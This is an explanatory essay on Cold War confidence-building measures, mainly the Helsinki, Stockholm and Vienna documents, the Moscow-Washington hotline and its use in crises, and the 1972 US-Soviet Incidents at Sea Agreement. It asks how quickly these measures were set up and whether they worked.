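# Confidence-building measures that rivals set up quickly, and why they worked

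## What is a confidence-building measure, and what counts as quick?

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step that makes a rival's actions easier to interpret, or an accidental clash less likely, without necessarily cutting the rival's forces. The best-known example is the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow. Most are more routine, such as a letter sent six weeks before an army exercise, a yearly list of tank regiments, or a code of signals for warships that pass close to each other. Governments that deeply distrusted each other have agreed on such steps within months, and occasionally within days. That speed is a good part of their appeal to people who now want similar measures for artificial intelligence (AI). Puscas, in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, found growing diplomatic support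 for the idea but very little multilateral discussion of what the measures would contain.

Puscas uses a standard UN definition of confidence-building measures as "planned procedures to prevent hostilities, to avert escalation, to reduce military tension" and to build mutual trust. Including trust is optimistic, because a neighbour that gets advance notice of an exercise learns some facts about that one exercise and can use them without trusting the army any more than before.

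The measures come in roughly five kinds, and many agreements mix them. Communication measures, such as hotlines, give rivals a standing link for emergencies. Rules of behaviour govern what forces may do when they meet. The main case is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA), which set rules for American and Soviet warships and naval aircraft operating near each other. Notification means telling the other side about an event, such as a missile test or an accident, before or soon after it happens. In a data exchange, governments trade agreed information on a regular schedule. Observation measures let foreign officers visit and observe in person.

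Other writers classify these measures differently. Puscas separates actions to take from actions to avoid, and notes that governments have promoted explicit restraints less often in multilateral talks than in bilateral or regional ones. Krepon, in *A Handbook of Confidence Building Measures For Regional Security*, notes that the measures can be tacit and informal, formal but private, or public. A tacit understanding needs no drafting and can start the same day, though it is hard for historians to date.

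### How an exercise can look like an attack

Suppose an army sends a division on its autumn exercise, forty kilometres from a border. Staff officers on the other side see tanks on rail wagons, fuel moving forward and field hospitals going up, all of which they would also see before an invasion. As a precaution, they cancel leave and move a brigade to the frontier. The first army had planned only to train, but it now sees its neighbour mobilising and keeps its division in the field with live ammunition.

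Political scientists call this trap the security dilemma. What one state does to protect itself makes its rival less safe, and the rival's response leaves the first state worse off than before. If shooting follows, the result is inadvertent escalation, a conflict that grows through accident or misreading although neither side wants it to.

A notification six weeks ahead interrupts this early, because the officers across the border can check what they see against a stated place, date and number of troops. It also helps if the neighbour does mean to invade. Once armies routinely announce their exercises, a large unannounced concentration of troops is itself a warning, so an attacker has to either give up some surprise or lie in writing.

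Arms limits, unlike CBMs, cut or cap the forces themselves. They usually need verification, meaning checks by inspection, sensors or intelligence that a state is keeping its promise, because a hidden armoured division could decide a war. They can therefore take longer to come into force. Two sets of talks opened in Vienna in March 1989, and both produced agreements in November 1990. The talks among 35 states produced a package of CBMs on 17 November, which came into force 45 days later. The talks among the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact produced the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which capped tanks and other heavy weapons. Governments signed it on 19 November, but it took effect only on 9 November 1992, after ratification.

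The boundary is not perfectly clean. Some CBMs forbid very large exercises unless the host announces them in time, and some come with inspectors.

### From surprise attack to Helsinki

The idea of confidence-building measures grew out of the fear of a surprise attack. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union open their skies to each other's photographic aircraft. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, objected and had his own plan for inspectors on the ground, but neither plan was carried out. That December the UN General Assembly voted 56 to 7, over Soviet opposition, to give priority to "such confidence building measures" as these two plans, so the phrase is older than the date usually given for it. In 1958 experts from five NATO and five Warsaw Pact countries met in Geneva for the Surprise Attack Conference and failed to agree. The Western side wanted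 more military transparency while the Eastern side wanted declarations and political or legal restraints, a disagreement that recurred at nearly every later negotiation.

Darilek (1998), in *East–West Confidence-Building*, counts the 1958 proposals, and others from 1962, as forerunners of the modern measures, and traces the hotline to two American proposals of the period. Darilek also recalls an earlier and less encouraging precedent. After the Second World War the occupying powers in Germany set up military liaison missions, ostensibly to improve relations, and all of them soon used the missions to gather intelligence. (This is an early form of the transparency-security trade-off, the problem that information which reassures a rival may also help it attack.)

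The term became standard with the *Helsinki Final Act* of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), whose 35 members were the United States, Canada and every European state except Albania. Preparatory talks began in November 1972, and leaders signed the Act on 1 August 1975. It addressed the danger of "misunderstanding or miscalculation of military activities" where governments lack clear and timely information. Its central military provision called for a state planning a manoeuvre of more than 25,000 troops to notify all the others at least 21 days ahead, giving the purpose, the area, and the types and numbers of forces. Notification rested "upon a voluntary basis", as did invitations to observers. For the Soviet Union, the provision covered only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its European frontier, which left out most of its territory.

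### Four dates

Whether a measure is quick depends on which two dates you compare, and people choose different ones. Four dates cover most of what matters.

- The first serious proposal is the day one government put to the other, through an official channel, a version concrete enough to accept or refuse.
- Acceptance in principle is the day the other side conceded the central feature, the one without which the rest had little point.
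- Signature is the day the parties committed themselves, whether by treaty, exchange of letters or joint statement.
- The first day of operation is the day somebody could actually use the measure. The date on which a text enters into force is a fair stand-in, but sometimes an early one.

Whether the Stockholm conference, which continued the work begun at Helsinki, counts as quick depends on the starting date. According to the background note to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*, NATO proposed a concrete package on 24 January 1984, and the Soviet Union signalled in late summer 1986 that it would accept on-site inspection. The conference adopted the agreement on 22 September 1986, and it came into force 101 days later, on 1 January 1987. Adoption came just under 32 months after NATO's proposal, but only weeks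 after the Soviet signal, so Stockholm is quick if measured from that signal. Measured from Eisenhower's plan to photograph Soviet territory, it took 31 years.

### The slow case: Stockholm and Vienna

Stockholm took nearly three years from proposal to operation, the span most people have in mind. It had first taken a follow-up meeting in Madrid, from November 1980 to September 1983, to agree on a mandate. The mandate asked for much more than Helsinki had, requiring measures that were militarily significant, politically binding, verifiable, and valid across the whole of Europe as far as the Urals.

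The State Department account attributes the delay mainly to a dispute over the conference's purpose. For eighteen months the Soviet Union and its allies pressed for broad declarations while NATO pressed for specific obligations. Working groups formed only at the end of 1985, and the Geneva summit between Reagan and Gorbachev gave them a political push. Even then a substantive result looked doubtful until Moscow changed its position on inspection. The Madrid mandate required the conference to finish by 19 September 1986, so that evening the delegates agreed to stop the clock and negotiated for three more days under the old date. A contemporary article, *Accord at Stockholm*, called the result the first arms control agreement since SALT II, the American-Soviet missile treaty of 1979.

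The delegates agreed to much stricter rules than those set at Helsinki. Governments had to announce exercises 42 days ahead instead of 21, and the threshold for notice fell from 25,000 troops to 13,000, or 300 tanks. The host of an exercise with more than 17,000 troops had to invite observers from every member state. Each government had to circulate a calendar of the next year's exercises by 15 November. An exercise of more than 40,000 troops could not go ahead unless it appeared in that calendar, and one of more than 75,000 needed two years' warning.

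Inspection was the main novelty. A government that doubted a neighbour's compliance could demand to inspect a particular area. The neighbour had to answer within 24 hours and let up to four inspectors into the country within 36. The inspectors then had 48 hours to work on the ground, in the air or both. A dispute over whether the request was reasonable could not delay the inspection. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, and hosts could keep inspectors away from sensitive installations.

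The advance-notice requirement also had a gap. Exercises that came as a surprise to the troops themselves had to be notified only when they started, and needed observers only if they ran beyond 72 hours. The exception had a legitimate purpose, since armies need to test their readiness, but it also allowed a state to move a division without warning and stay within the rules.

The next round went faster. Talks opened in Vienna on 9 March 1989 and ended on 17 November 1990 with OSCE's *Document of the Negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1990), usually called the Vienna Document. (The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, the OSCE, is the conference's successor.) It kept the Stockholm rules and added a yearly data exchange. By 15 December each government would report its land and air units down to the brigade, regiment or air wing, including their headquarters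 locations, personnel strength and numbers of major weapons. Other states could send two-person teams to check a sample. A government worried by unusual troop movements could ask for an explanation, which was due within 48 hours, and could then call a meeting within another 48. The capitals would also set up a direct communications network, staffed around the clock.

The Vienna Document shows why the fourth date must be chosen carefully. It came into force on 1 January 1991, but governments had until 15 April to name their contact points and hand over the first data, and the checking visits began on 1 July. For a new kind of data exchange, the starting date should be the day the data arrived. The document was revised in 1992, 1994 and 1999. The next full revision, OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011*, came into force eleven days after its adoption, but it ended an eleven-year deadlock.

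### What "worked" can mean

People who say that a measure worked may mean that officials used it, that the parties obeyed it, that dangerous incidents became rarer, or that it eased a crisis, meaning that someone in charge learned something through it and acted differently. A measure can succeed in one of these ways and fail in another.

The Vienna Document met the test of use in 2014, the first year of the war between Russia and Ukraine, though the war continued. According to the encyclopedia entry *Vienna Document*, by October of that year 27 states had carried out 19 verification actions in Ukraine, and 11 states, including Ukraine, had carried out five in Russia. Inspectors could not enter the regions outside the Ukrainian government's control, where they had the most to find out.

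Compliance broke down just before the invasion of Ukraine, when inspections mattered most. In January 2022, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Latvia asked to inspect Russian activity around a joint exercise with Belarus. Russia refused, citing Covid-19, and then stopped hosting inspections altogether. It invaded in February. The refusal arguably still gave the neighbours some information, because a government running a routine exercise could easily have shown that it was routine. That is a much weaker benefit than the drafters intended.

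Non-compliance has since become mutual. In *Implementation of OSCE politico-military commitments*, a statement to the OSCE for the Russian delegation, Kravchenko (2025) argued that Russia could not send its data while others broke the rules, and that its opponents had passed information about Russian sites to a third party, which used it for strikes. He listed Western lapses by country and form number: no annual calendar from Czechia or Ukraine, and late ones from France and Greece. A later statement by the Delegation of the Russian Federation added that Estonia, France, Germany and the Netherlands openly declined to invite Russian observers. Russia has an obvious interest in spreading the blame, and its own refusals came before the lapses it lists. But those lapses are specific enough for other members to check, and they fit the common pattern of one side citing the other's breach to justify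 its own.

A drop in incidents is harder to establish. It takes counts from before and after the measure, and some idea of how often the forces met, since ships that stay in port have no near misses. For the Stockholm agreement the count is nearly useless, because it was meant to prevent a war starting from a misread exercise, and Europe had seen no such war between 1945 and the agreement either.

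The strongest claim is that a measure eased a crisis, and it has the thinnest evidence. Supporting it requires documents or testimony from people who were there, and those people often helped build the channel.

Puscas concedes that confidence-building measures have not always succeeded. There are probably more failures than the literature suggests, because researchers seldom write at length about a proposal that got no reply or a telephone line that two armies let lapse. The quick cases are a smaller group still, drawn only from the successes. Someone who studies only those can list what they had in common but can't tell whether the stalled proposals had the same features.

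It is also hard to tell how much these measures help because rivals tend to sign them when relations are already improving. Stockholm's breakthrough came under Gorbachev, after a summit, and the calmer Europe of the late 1980s may owe much more to him than to the 42-day rule.

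## How was the Moscow-Washington hotline built in months, and did it help?

The hotline began working on 30 August 1963, 261 days after the United States proposed it on 12 December 1962. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) traces the idea to 1958, when the strategist Thomas Schelling and Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, suggested to American officials a direct link with Moscow. In 1960 Gorkin raised it with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and with John F. Kennedy, then running for president, and both liked it. In 1961 Secretary of State Dean Rusk advised Kennedy to propose a telephone line at the Vienna summit, but nobody brought it up there. The two governments still had no agreement when the Cuban missile crisis began in October 1962.

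### Out of the disarmament package

The hotline was delayed partly because both governments had proposed it within draft treaties on general and complete disarmament. The United States included "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government in its draft in April 1962, and the Soviet Union added something similar to its own in July. But according to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history published by the Federation of American Scientists, Moscow would not separate such measures from the rest of its programme. A telegraph line therefore had to wait for an agreement on general disarmament.

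During the Cuban Missile Crisis, officials had to encode, transmit, decode, translate and deliver every message between the leaders, as ScienceNordic's *Red, white, and hot telephones* explains. Time magazine reported in 1963 that some exchanges had taken as long as seven hours. Khrushchev broadcast one reply on Radio Moscow because the diplomatic route was too slow. Miller (2020) recounts in *Nuclear Hotlines* that Kennedy's advisers at one point had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess which one reflected Moscow's intentions.

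On 12 December the United States gave the disarmament conference in Geneva a working paper on reducing the risk of war by accident or miscalculation. It proposed several measures, including a link between capitals, that governments could adopt together or one at a time. The Soviet Union accepted the link on 5 April 1963, 114 days later. Miller notes that the acceptance surprised officials in Washington, who attributed it to Cuba.

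Cuba and the separate offer came within weeks of each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Khrushchev was already interested in the idea before the crisis, but the crisis probably made it urgent enough for Moscow to drop its all-or-nothing rule. Fear alone did not produce much other agreement at Geneva. New Zealand Press Association's *U.S. Cool To U.K. "Hot Line" Interest* reported that the conference's draft report in April recorded no progress on a test ban, on general disarmament or on the smaller measures linked to it. The chief Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, called the hotline the only positive achievement of the conference's first year. It was also unusually easy to agree on, since it required no troop movements or cross-border inspections.

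The Americans kept the talks small as well. Tsarapkin met his American counterpart, Charles Stelle, in private on 9 April. The British hinted that they would like to join, but American officials feared that France would be next and that the hot line would turn into a "hot network". Telecommunications experts then had only two governments to satisfy as they worked out the details. Stelle and Tsarapkin signed the agreement on 20 June, 72 days after that first private meeting, and it took effect the same day.

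The line opened on 30 August, 71 days after signature. Crypto Museum, a website on the history of encryption, gives the opening date as 13 July, but that would have left only about three weeks to exchange and install the equipment. The link took sixteen months if counted from the American draft treaty of April 1962 rather than the December paper, and five years if counted from the proposals by Schelling and Gorkin.

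### What the two governments signed

The *Memorandum of Understanding* is very short. The two governments agreed to set up a direct link "as soon as technically feasible", for use in an emergency. Each would run the part of the link on its own territory, keep it working continuously, and deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government. A technical annex covered the rest.

The main circuit was a telegraph cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier let the operators at each end coordinate, and would carry the leaders' messages if the cable failed. Washington would write in English and Moscow in Russian, so the governments gave each other four sets of teleprinters, with a year's spare parts, tools and manuals. Each paid for the stretch of cable nearest to it, and they split the cost of the stretch between London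 and Helsinki.

Encryption was the delicate part, because the two governments spied on each other and neither wanted to expose its ciphers. The United States sold the Soviet Union four sets of encoding machines that used punched key tapes. Each government prepared the tapes for the messages it would send and gave the other side's embassy the copies needed to read them. This kept the traffic secret from outsiders without either side revealing how it protected its other communications.

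The two sides set up the hotline in 71 days largely because they leased existing circuits and followed international telegraph standards, so they had to invent very little.

The negotiators deliberately left the hotline's political use vague. The memorandum did not define an emergency or require either government to send or answer messages. The United States had argued in its December working paper that listing every possible use in advance was neither necessary nor desirable, and gave one example, a military crisis that directly threatened either country and moved too fast for normal consultation. The memorandum also left operating instructions to agencies that each government would name, which could revise them between themselves. This saved weeks of argument but left each leader free to decide what the line was for.

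The hotline carried text because a telephone seemed dangerous. Time reported that Kennedy thought a few heated words on the phone might lead to war. Officials also worried about hasty decisions and bad translation. A written message gives the reader time to think and lets a translator check the original.

Operators at both ends have worked in shifts around the clock and tested the line every hour, with Washington sending on even hours and Moscow on odd ones. They send neutral texts, such as passages from encyclopedias and literature, that nobody could mistake for a signal. These tests kept the machines working but didn't prepare senior leaders. The American terminal was in the Pentagon, and Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara had the line extended to the White House only after he learned this, according to The Liberty Incident, a website that publishes declassified hotline messages.

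### The Six-Day War, 1967

The hotline's first real test came with the Six-Day War in June 1967. In the three weeks before the war, Egypt expelled UN troops from Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Neither Washington nor Moscow used the hotline in those weeks, although it was meant to prevent war and was arguably most useful then. President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote to each other through ordinary channels, and Kosygin did not answer Johnson's last letter.

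Israel attacked on 5 June. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the day's events, the line's first substantive message arrived from Kosygin at 7:59 that morning, Washington time. The American diplomat Llewellyn Thompson recalled in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* on the exchanges that the Soviet side asked more than once whether Johnson was physically at the machine. By 10 June the two leaders had sent 19 messages, and the Americans had used the line one other time to repeat a telegram from Rusk. Kosygin began all but one of the exchanges.

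Kosygin's opening message asked Johnson to restrain Israel and offered little in return. Simon and Simon suspect the Politburo had drafted it before the war to buy time for the Arab armies. The message mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had been fighting for hours. Kosygin had also inspected the hotline machine earlier and said he might need it soon.

The hotline had a clearer effect the next day. Soviet newspapers were accusing the United States of taking part in the fighting, and American diplomats had already complained with little result. Johnson repeated the complaint on the hotline, telling Kosygin that "you know where our carriers are". Moscow then asked its ships in the Mediterranean whether American aircraft had joined the attack on Egypt. They reported that none had, and the charge disappeared from the Soviet press. Kosygin never told Johnson about the inquiry,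 so the Americans kept rebutting an accusation that Moscow had privately dropped.

On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*. Johnson was sending forces towards the scene, close to the fighting, and Soviet commanders could easily have thought the United States was entering the war. In the only exchange he began, Johnson explained to Kosygin that the forces were going only to investigate. Kosygin, who learned of the attack from this message, passed the explanation to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. The Americans also sent word through the embassies, and Moscow might have held back anyway. Still, this case comes closest to what the designers had in mind, because one leader explained a military movement before the other could misread it, and the other acted on the explanation.

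Two days later Kosygin used the same line to make a threat. Israel was advancing into Syria despite a ceasefire resolution, and he warned that unless it stopped, the Soviet Union would take the steps it thought necessary, "including military". CIA Director Richard Helms recalled in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* of the White House meeting that Thompson checked the Russian original to make sure the word "military" was there. One official left to press the Israeli ambassador for a ceasefire, and Johnson ordered the Sixth Fleet towards the Syrian coast.

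Johnson's replies contained no counter-threat. He told Kosygin that Israel seemed about to stop and asked him to contact Damascus, where the United States no longer had an embassy, which Kosygin did. The two men exchanged six messages in a little over three hours, and the fighting ended that day. Miller judges that the hotline intensified the crisis at one critical moment, and that the crisis ended partly because Israel had finished taking the Golan Heights. Simon and Simon give most of the credit to calm officials in Washington. The hotline let Johnson answer Kosygin's threat within the morning, but Kosygin had also used it to send the threat.

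The hotline was also faster than the governments using it. On 6 June, Moscow took about ten hours to send a message whose content the Politburo had already settled, while its UN delegation kept negotiating on old instructions. On 10 June, while the leaders were exchanging messages, a KGB officer arranged lunch with an American official to find out how Washington would respond to Soviet intervention, but by the time they met, the answer no longer mattered.

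### India and Pakistan, and the Yom Kippur War

The next crisis message came four years later, in December 1971, during the war between India and Pakistan. President Richard Nixon wrote to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that "time is of the essence to avoid consequences neither of us want". A handwritten note on the U.S. State Department's *Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev* shows that it went by hotline. Henry Kissinger, who drafted it with his aide Alexander Haig, later wrote that the aim was to keep up the pressure on Moscow. India had won in the east within days, and the message is hard to credit with any particular effect.

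The October 1973 war left a fuller record, which *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline* (Simon and Simon, 2020) examines message by message. By then ordinary diplomatic channels were faster than the hotline, and Brezhnev and Nixon sent only eight of their 30 messages that month on it. Brezhnev began both rounds of hotline messages. On 23 October he complained that Israel was breaking the ceasefire Moscow and Washington had just arranged. Nixon answered quickly, promised to press Israel, and agreed to a second Security Council resolution.

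On 24 October, at the most dangerous point of the war, Brezhnev used ordinary channels rather than the hotline to propose that the two powers send troops to enforce the ceasefire, and warned that the Soviet Union might otherwise go in alone. The United States raised its forces to DEFCON 3, a heightened state of nuclear readiness, and Brezhnev waited eight hours for a reply. He went back to the hotline only late on 26 October, when Moscow had already backed down and the ceasefire was taking hold. Nixon replied twice on 27 October, the second time to report that supplies had reached the surrounded Egyptian Third Army. Most of the reassurances the two leaders exchanged on the hotline came after the worst was over, although an account published in January 2025 by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ describes them as having defused the alert.

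### Carter's six exchanges

Jimmy Carter used the line more freely than any president before him. *Emotion norm violations in small communities* (Simon and Simon, 2024) compiles all his known exchanges with Brezhnev, and Carter began every one.

| Carter's message | Subject | Brezhnev's response |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March 1977 | Talks on limiting nuclear missiles | Answered through ordinary channels |
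| 5 October 1978 | Civil war in Lebanon | Cordial reply the next day |
| 17 February 1979 | China's invasion of Vietnam | Dismissive reply the next day |
| 25 September 1979 | A Soviet brigade in Cuba | Refusal two days later |
| 29 December 1979 | Soviet invasion of Afghanistan | Angry reply the same day |
| 3 and 7 December 1980 | Possible Soviet intervention in Poland | None |

None of these was a crisis likely to lead to war between the two powers. Carter's staff had briefed him on the line's purpose, and he knew that his 1977 message did not fit it. Moscow was alarmed when the machine started up over an arms negotiation, and privately asked him not to use the line that way again.

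Carter's hotline messages in 1979 brought about none of the changes he wanted. In February he meant to assure Brezhnev that he had not colluded with China, whose leader, Deng Xiaoping, had just visited the United States. The message that was sent left out this assurance and instead contained a lecture on the use of force. Brezhnev told Carter to take his appeal to Beijing and asked whether the timing of Deng's visit was a coincidence. In September Carter wanted the Soviet Union to withdraw a brigade that had been in Cuba since 1962. Brezhnev answered that the training centre there would stay. After the invasion of Afghanistan, Carter demanded a prompt withdrawal. He then discussed Brezhnev's reply on television and called it false, and Soviet troops stayed for nine years.

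Simon and Simon argue that Brezhnev kept answering Carter because he valued the line and wanted to keep it in use, even as his replies grew as harsh as Carter's messages. He stopped in December 1980, when Carter had lost the election and ignoring him carried no risk. That explanation is plausible, but Brezhnev may have had nothing to add on Poland.

### Why scholars disagree about its value

Miller argues for the hotline as a form of insurance. Leaders may need to talk to avoid a war, limit one or end one, and they can't count on setting up a link once fighting starts. He doesn't claim that the hotline calms people. A leader can leave it unused, or use it to bully or deceive.

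In their 2020 article, Simon and Simon ask why leaders went back to the hotline if ordinary channels had caught up by the late 1960s. They argue that it lets two leaders who distrust each other act for a few days as if they did not. By choosing the line, a leader signals that he is dropping the usual suspicion and expects the same in return. Simon and Simon expect this to work only when both sides see a crisis, the messages stay private between the two leaders, and the leaders have no reliable personal trust to draw on.

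Some evidence supports them. Johnson's complaint about the Soviet press had more effect when sent over the hotline than when made through diplomats, and Kosygin cited Johnson's personal word when the Egyptian ambassador insisted that American forces had taken part. But a message from the president might carry weight through any channel. The theory also rests on two crises that both ended well. Its proponents concede that this is suited only to an early stage of research. In 2017 they described Kosygin's first message of 1967 as vague, lacking urgency and apparently a diversion, but in 2020 they read it as a turn towards cooperation. If the same text can support both readings, the message records alone can't settle the matter.

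*The Origins, Use and Development of Hot Line Diplomacy* (2006), a paper for the Dutch institute Clingendael, argues that since 1962 governments have valued hotlines more for prestige than for their use in crises. That fits Britain's attempt to join in 1963, and perhaps the lines that France and Britain got to Moscow in 1966 and 1967. It fits even better the line that the United States and India set up in 2015, which an American official said was for close partners and had nothing to do with crises. The argument is less convincing for the Moscow-Washington line, which leaders used in eleven known episodes during the Cold War, seldom with any publicity.

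Taylor and Bean (2022) argue in *Close Calls* that underlying these disputes are several competing meanings of "communication" among people who write about nuclear hotlines. One meaning is delivering a text quickly, which the line did well. Getting the other side to believe the text is much harder.

### Upgrades, and the line today

Upgrading the hotline took longer than building it. On 30 September 1971 the two governments agreed to add two satellite circuits, one American and one Soviet, because they doubted that the cable and radio links would survive an emergency. The satellite circuits began working only in January 1978, more than six years later. The governments then shut down the radio circuit and kept the cable as a backup.

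The next upgrade began with a study that Congress had ordered. President Ronald Reagan proposed adding fax machines in May 1983, talks opened that August, and the two sides signed on 17 July 1984. The machines could send maps and charts, and they sent text much faster than the teleprinters. They were running by 1986, and that year Mikhail Gorbachev sent Reagan a fifteen-page handwritten letter over the line, which RTÉ credits with helping the two men get on. Email followed in January 2008.

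Desmond Ball, who studied nuclear command systems, concluded in 1991 that the hotline still could not survive a full nuclear exchange between the two countries. It would probably fail just when their leaders needed it to stop the war.

The hotline's present status is a little unclear. The Star's *Moscow-Washington hotline not in use now* (2024) reported that in November 2024 the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, answered "No" when asked whether the channel was still active. He said that the presidents had a newer protected channel, which could also carry video, and that they had not used it lately. Their last call had been on 12 February 2022, twelve days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. After Joe Biden left office, Peskov told reporters that the hotline remained in place and that Biden's administration had hardly used it, according to the Russian news agency TASS. Both statements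 can be true if operators keep the line running but presidents don't use it.

Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump now talk by telephone, the medium Kennedy distrusted. They spoke for about an hour in September 2026 (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Putin assured Trump that Russia is not planning to attack Europe*, 2026). In June, Peskov said officials could arrange such calls quite quickly, although each needed serious preparation (Interfax, *Putin-Trump phone call not on agenda for now*, 2026).

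## How did two rival navies agree on rules for encounters at sea?

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union addressed dangerous encounters between their warships in the Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA). The Moscow-Washington hotline let the two heads of government write to each other, but it couldn't help a destroyer captain who had seconds to decide whether the captain of a Soviet warship crossing his bow was bluffing. Naval officers settled the text in about eighteen days of talks, but only after Washington had waited 32 months for Moscow to agree to negotiate.

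### Games of chicken

For the first fifteen years of the Cold War, dangerous encounters happened mostly in the air. American aircraft flew along the Soviet frontier, and sometimes over it, to locate radars, and Soviet fighters attacked them. Accounts of the losses differ. McKinney's review of *Incidents at Sea* (2019), a book by the American naval historian David Winkler, gives the death toll as more than a hundred airmen. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, cite a count of over 200 Americans lost.

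Satellites took over much of this spying after 1960, and the friction moved to the sea. The United States had just fired a ballistic missile from a submerged submarine, which persuaded Soviet leaders that they needed a stronger navy after all. The first new ships to trouble the Americans were intelligence vessels that looked like trawlers. They shadowed American warships, got in their way on purpose and occasionally caused a collision. They carried no weapons, so a collision was unlikely to start a battle.

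By the late 1960s, Soviet warships were appearing wherever the US Navy operated, and in 1967 American and Soviet ships scraped hulls in the Sea of Japan. Aircraft flew low over decks. Crews rehearsed attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, and shone searchlights at the bridge, which could dazzle the people steering.

Redden and Saunders argue that encounters at sea were more likely to get out of hand than the earlier ones in the air. An air incident involved a few planes under constant orders from the ground, while a collision at sea could draw in every ship nearby before either capital heard about it. The Soviet navy's Okean 70 exercise in 1970, with more than 200 vessels in several parts of the world, showed how many ships could be nearby.

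Simulated attacks were the worst of these encounters, since a captain with a launcher pointed at him sees roughly what he would see just before a real attack. Moss, a historian at the U.S. Naval War College, notes in a 2018 article for the U.S. Naval Institute that American rules of engagement now require a commander to defend the ship against demonstrated hostile intent, and that intent is hard to judge during a tense encounter.

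### Thirty-two months of waiting

In March 1968 the State Department proposed talks on the "safety of the sea" to the Soviet foreign ministry, but Moscow put them off. Incidents still became much rarer from late 1968 through 1969. Redden and Saunders count American complaints among several causes, so protests can apparently win some restraint even without an agreement. The lull ended with the Soviet naval exercise Okean 70, and in April 1970 a Soviet warship and an American destroyer had a serious collision. That November the Soviet Union accepted the invitation to talks, to some surprise in Washington.

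Redden and Saunders think fear of escalation was probably Moscow's main motive, though they acknowledge that the evidence is too limited to rank the motives. The best clue comes from a Soviet interpreter, who said privately during the negotiations that naval leaders worried that some of their young officers lacked the maturity or ship-handling skill to command far from home, close to the US Navy.

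Moscow also had more to protect than it had in 1968. Its own spy ships and long-range aircraft now watched the American coasts and fleets, so American harassment could hurt it too. Its merchant fleet had outgrown the navy's ability to guard it. No other Soviet service had a formal relationship with its American counterpart, and the Soviet navy may have wanted one because it would help the navy compete for budgets at home. Relations in general were also warming, with the Non-Proliferation Treaty signed and talks on nuclear missiles under way.

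Most of this account is reconstructed from American sources. McKinney complains that Winkler interviewed or wrote to nearly every important American in the story but used almost no Russian sources, and later writers rely heavily on Winkler. Explanations of why Moscow changed its mind in 1970 are therefore partly guesswork, and its reasons for holding out for 32 months are even less clear.

### Eighteen days of talks

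After the Soviet acceptance nearly eleven months passed before anyone sat down, while departments in Washington worked laboriously towards a common position. The Federation of American Scientists dates the two rounds to 1 October 1971, in Moscow, and 17 May 1972, in Washington. Each lasted nine days, according to Smith's encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. (The second date probably marks the end of that round, since nine days from 17 May would have run into the signing in Moscow.)

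Smith, writing from a naval point of view, attributes the quick agreement to the naval staffs who negotiated it, because they kept the talks practical and away from political attention. Both delegations knew the danger of crossing a carrier's bow, and both could build on existing law, chiefly the 1958 Geneva Convention on the High Seas and the ordinary rules for avoiding collisions. Another serious collision between a Soviet warship and an American destroyer, in the same month as the first round of talks, must also have helped.

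A political deadline also helped. In the week of the first round, the two governments announced that President Nixon would visit Moscow in May, and both then wanted agreements to sign there. John Warner, who had led the American negotiators and was by now Secretary of the Navy, signed INCSEA with Admiral Sergei Gorshkov on 25 May 1972. The agreement took effect the same day, according to the State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas*. It was one of nearly a dozen agreements at the summit, and the press paid far more attention to the treaty limiting missile defences.

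The negotiators finished the text less than eight months after the first session opened. The two sides signed it eighteen months after the Soviet acceptance, compared with eleven weeks for the hotline, and more than four years after the American proposal. In November 1970 Moscow had agreed only to hold talks, and it conceded the main point of substance during the negotiations.

### What the rules ask of a captain

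The Federation of American Scientists summarises the rules, most of which would be familiar to any competent seaman. Commanders must take steps to avoid collision. They must not manoeuvre where sea traffic is heavy or interfere with the other navy's formations. The two navies also agreed not to hinder flight operations, which matters because a carrier launching aircraft has to hold a steady course into the wind and cannot easily dodge.

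A ship watching the other side must keep far enough away to avoid "embarrassing or endangering the ships under surveillance". Neither navy had to give up any intelligence gathering, and the two sides probably would not have agreed otherwise.

Crews may not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or light up their bridges. Pilots must use the greatest caution when approaching the other side's ships and aircraft. They may not perform aerobatics over ships or drop anything hazardous near them.

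Other rules help captains know what the other ship is about to do. Ships manoeuvring close together use international signals, plus coded ones the navies added, for example to show that a ship is towing survey equipment. When one navy's submarines are exercising near the other's ships, it must warn those ships. Each government also gives notice, usually three to five days ahead, of planned actions that might endanger ships or aircraft in flight.

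When something goes wrong, one navy complains directly to the other through its naval attachés, without going through foreign ministries. Attachés are officers whom each navy posts to its embassy in the other's capital. McKinney reports that Winkler considers this channel and the yearly review meeting essential to the agreement's long life.

Each navy was present at every encounter and could see whether the other had kept the rules, so the two sides needed no inspectors. They could still argue about who had provoked whom.

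### What the negotiators left out

The hardest question in the talks was how close ships and aircraft could come to each other. Soviet negotiators wanted a fixed limit, but the Americans refused and insisted on general standards of conduct, in line with the rules of the road. Moss writes that the agreement was possible only because the Soviets gave way, on the promise that the two sides could return to the issue later.

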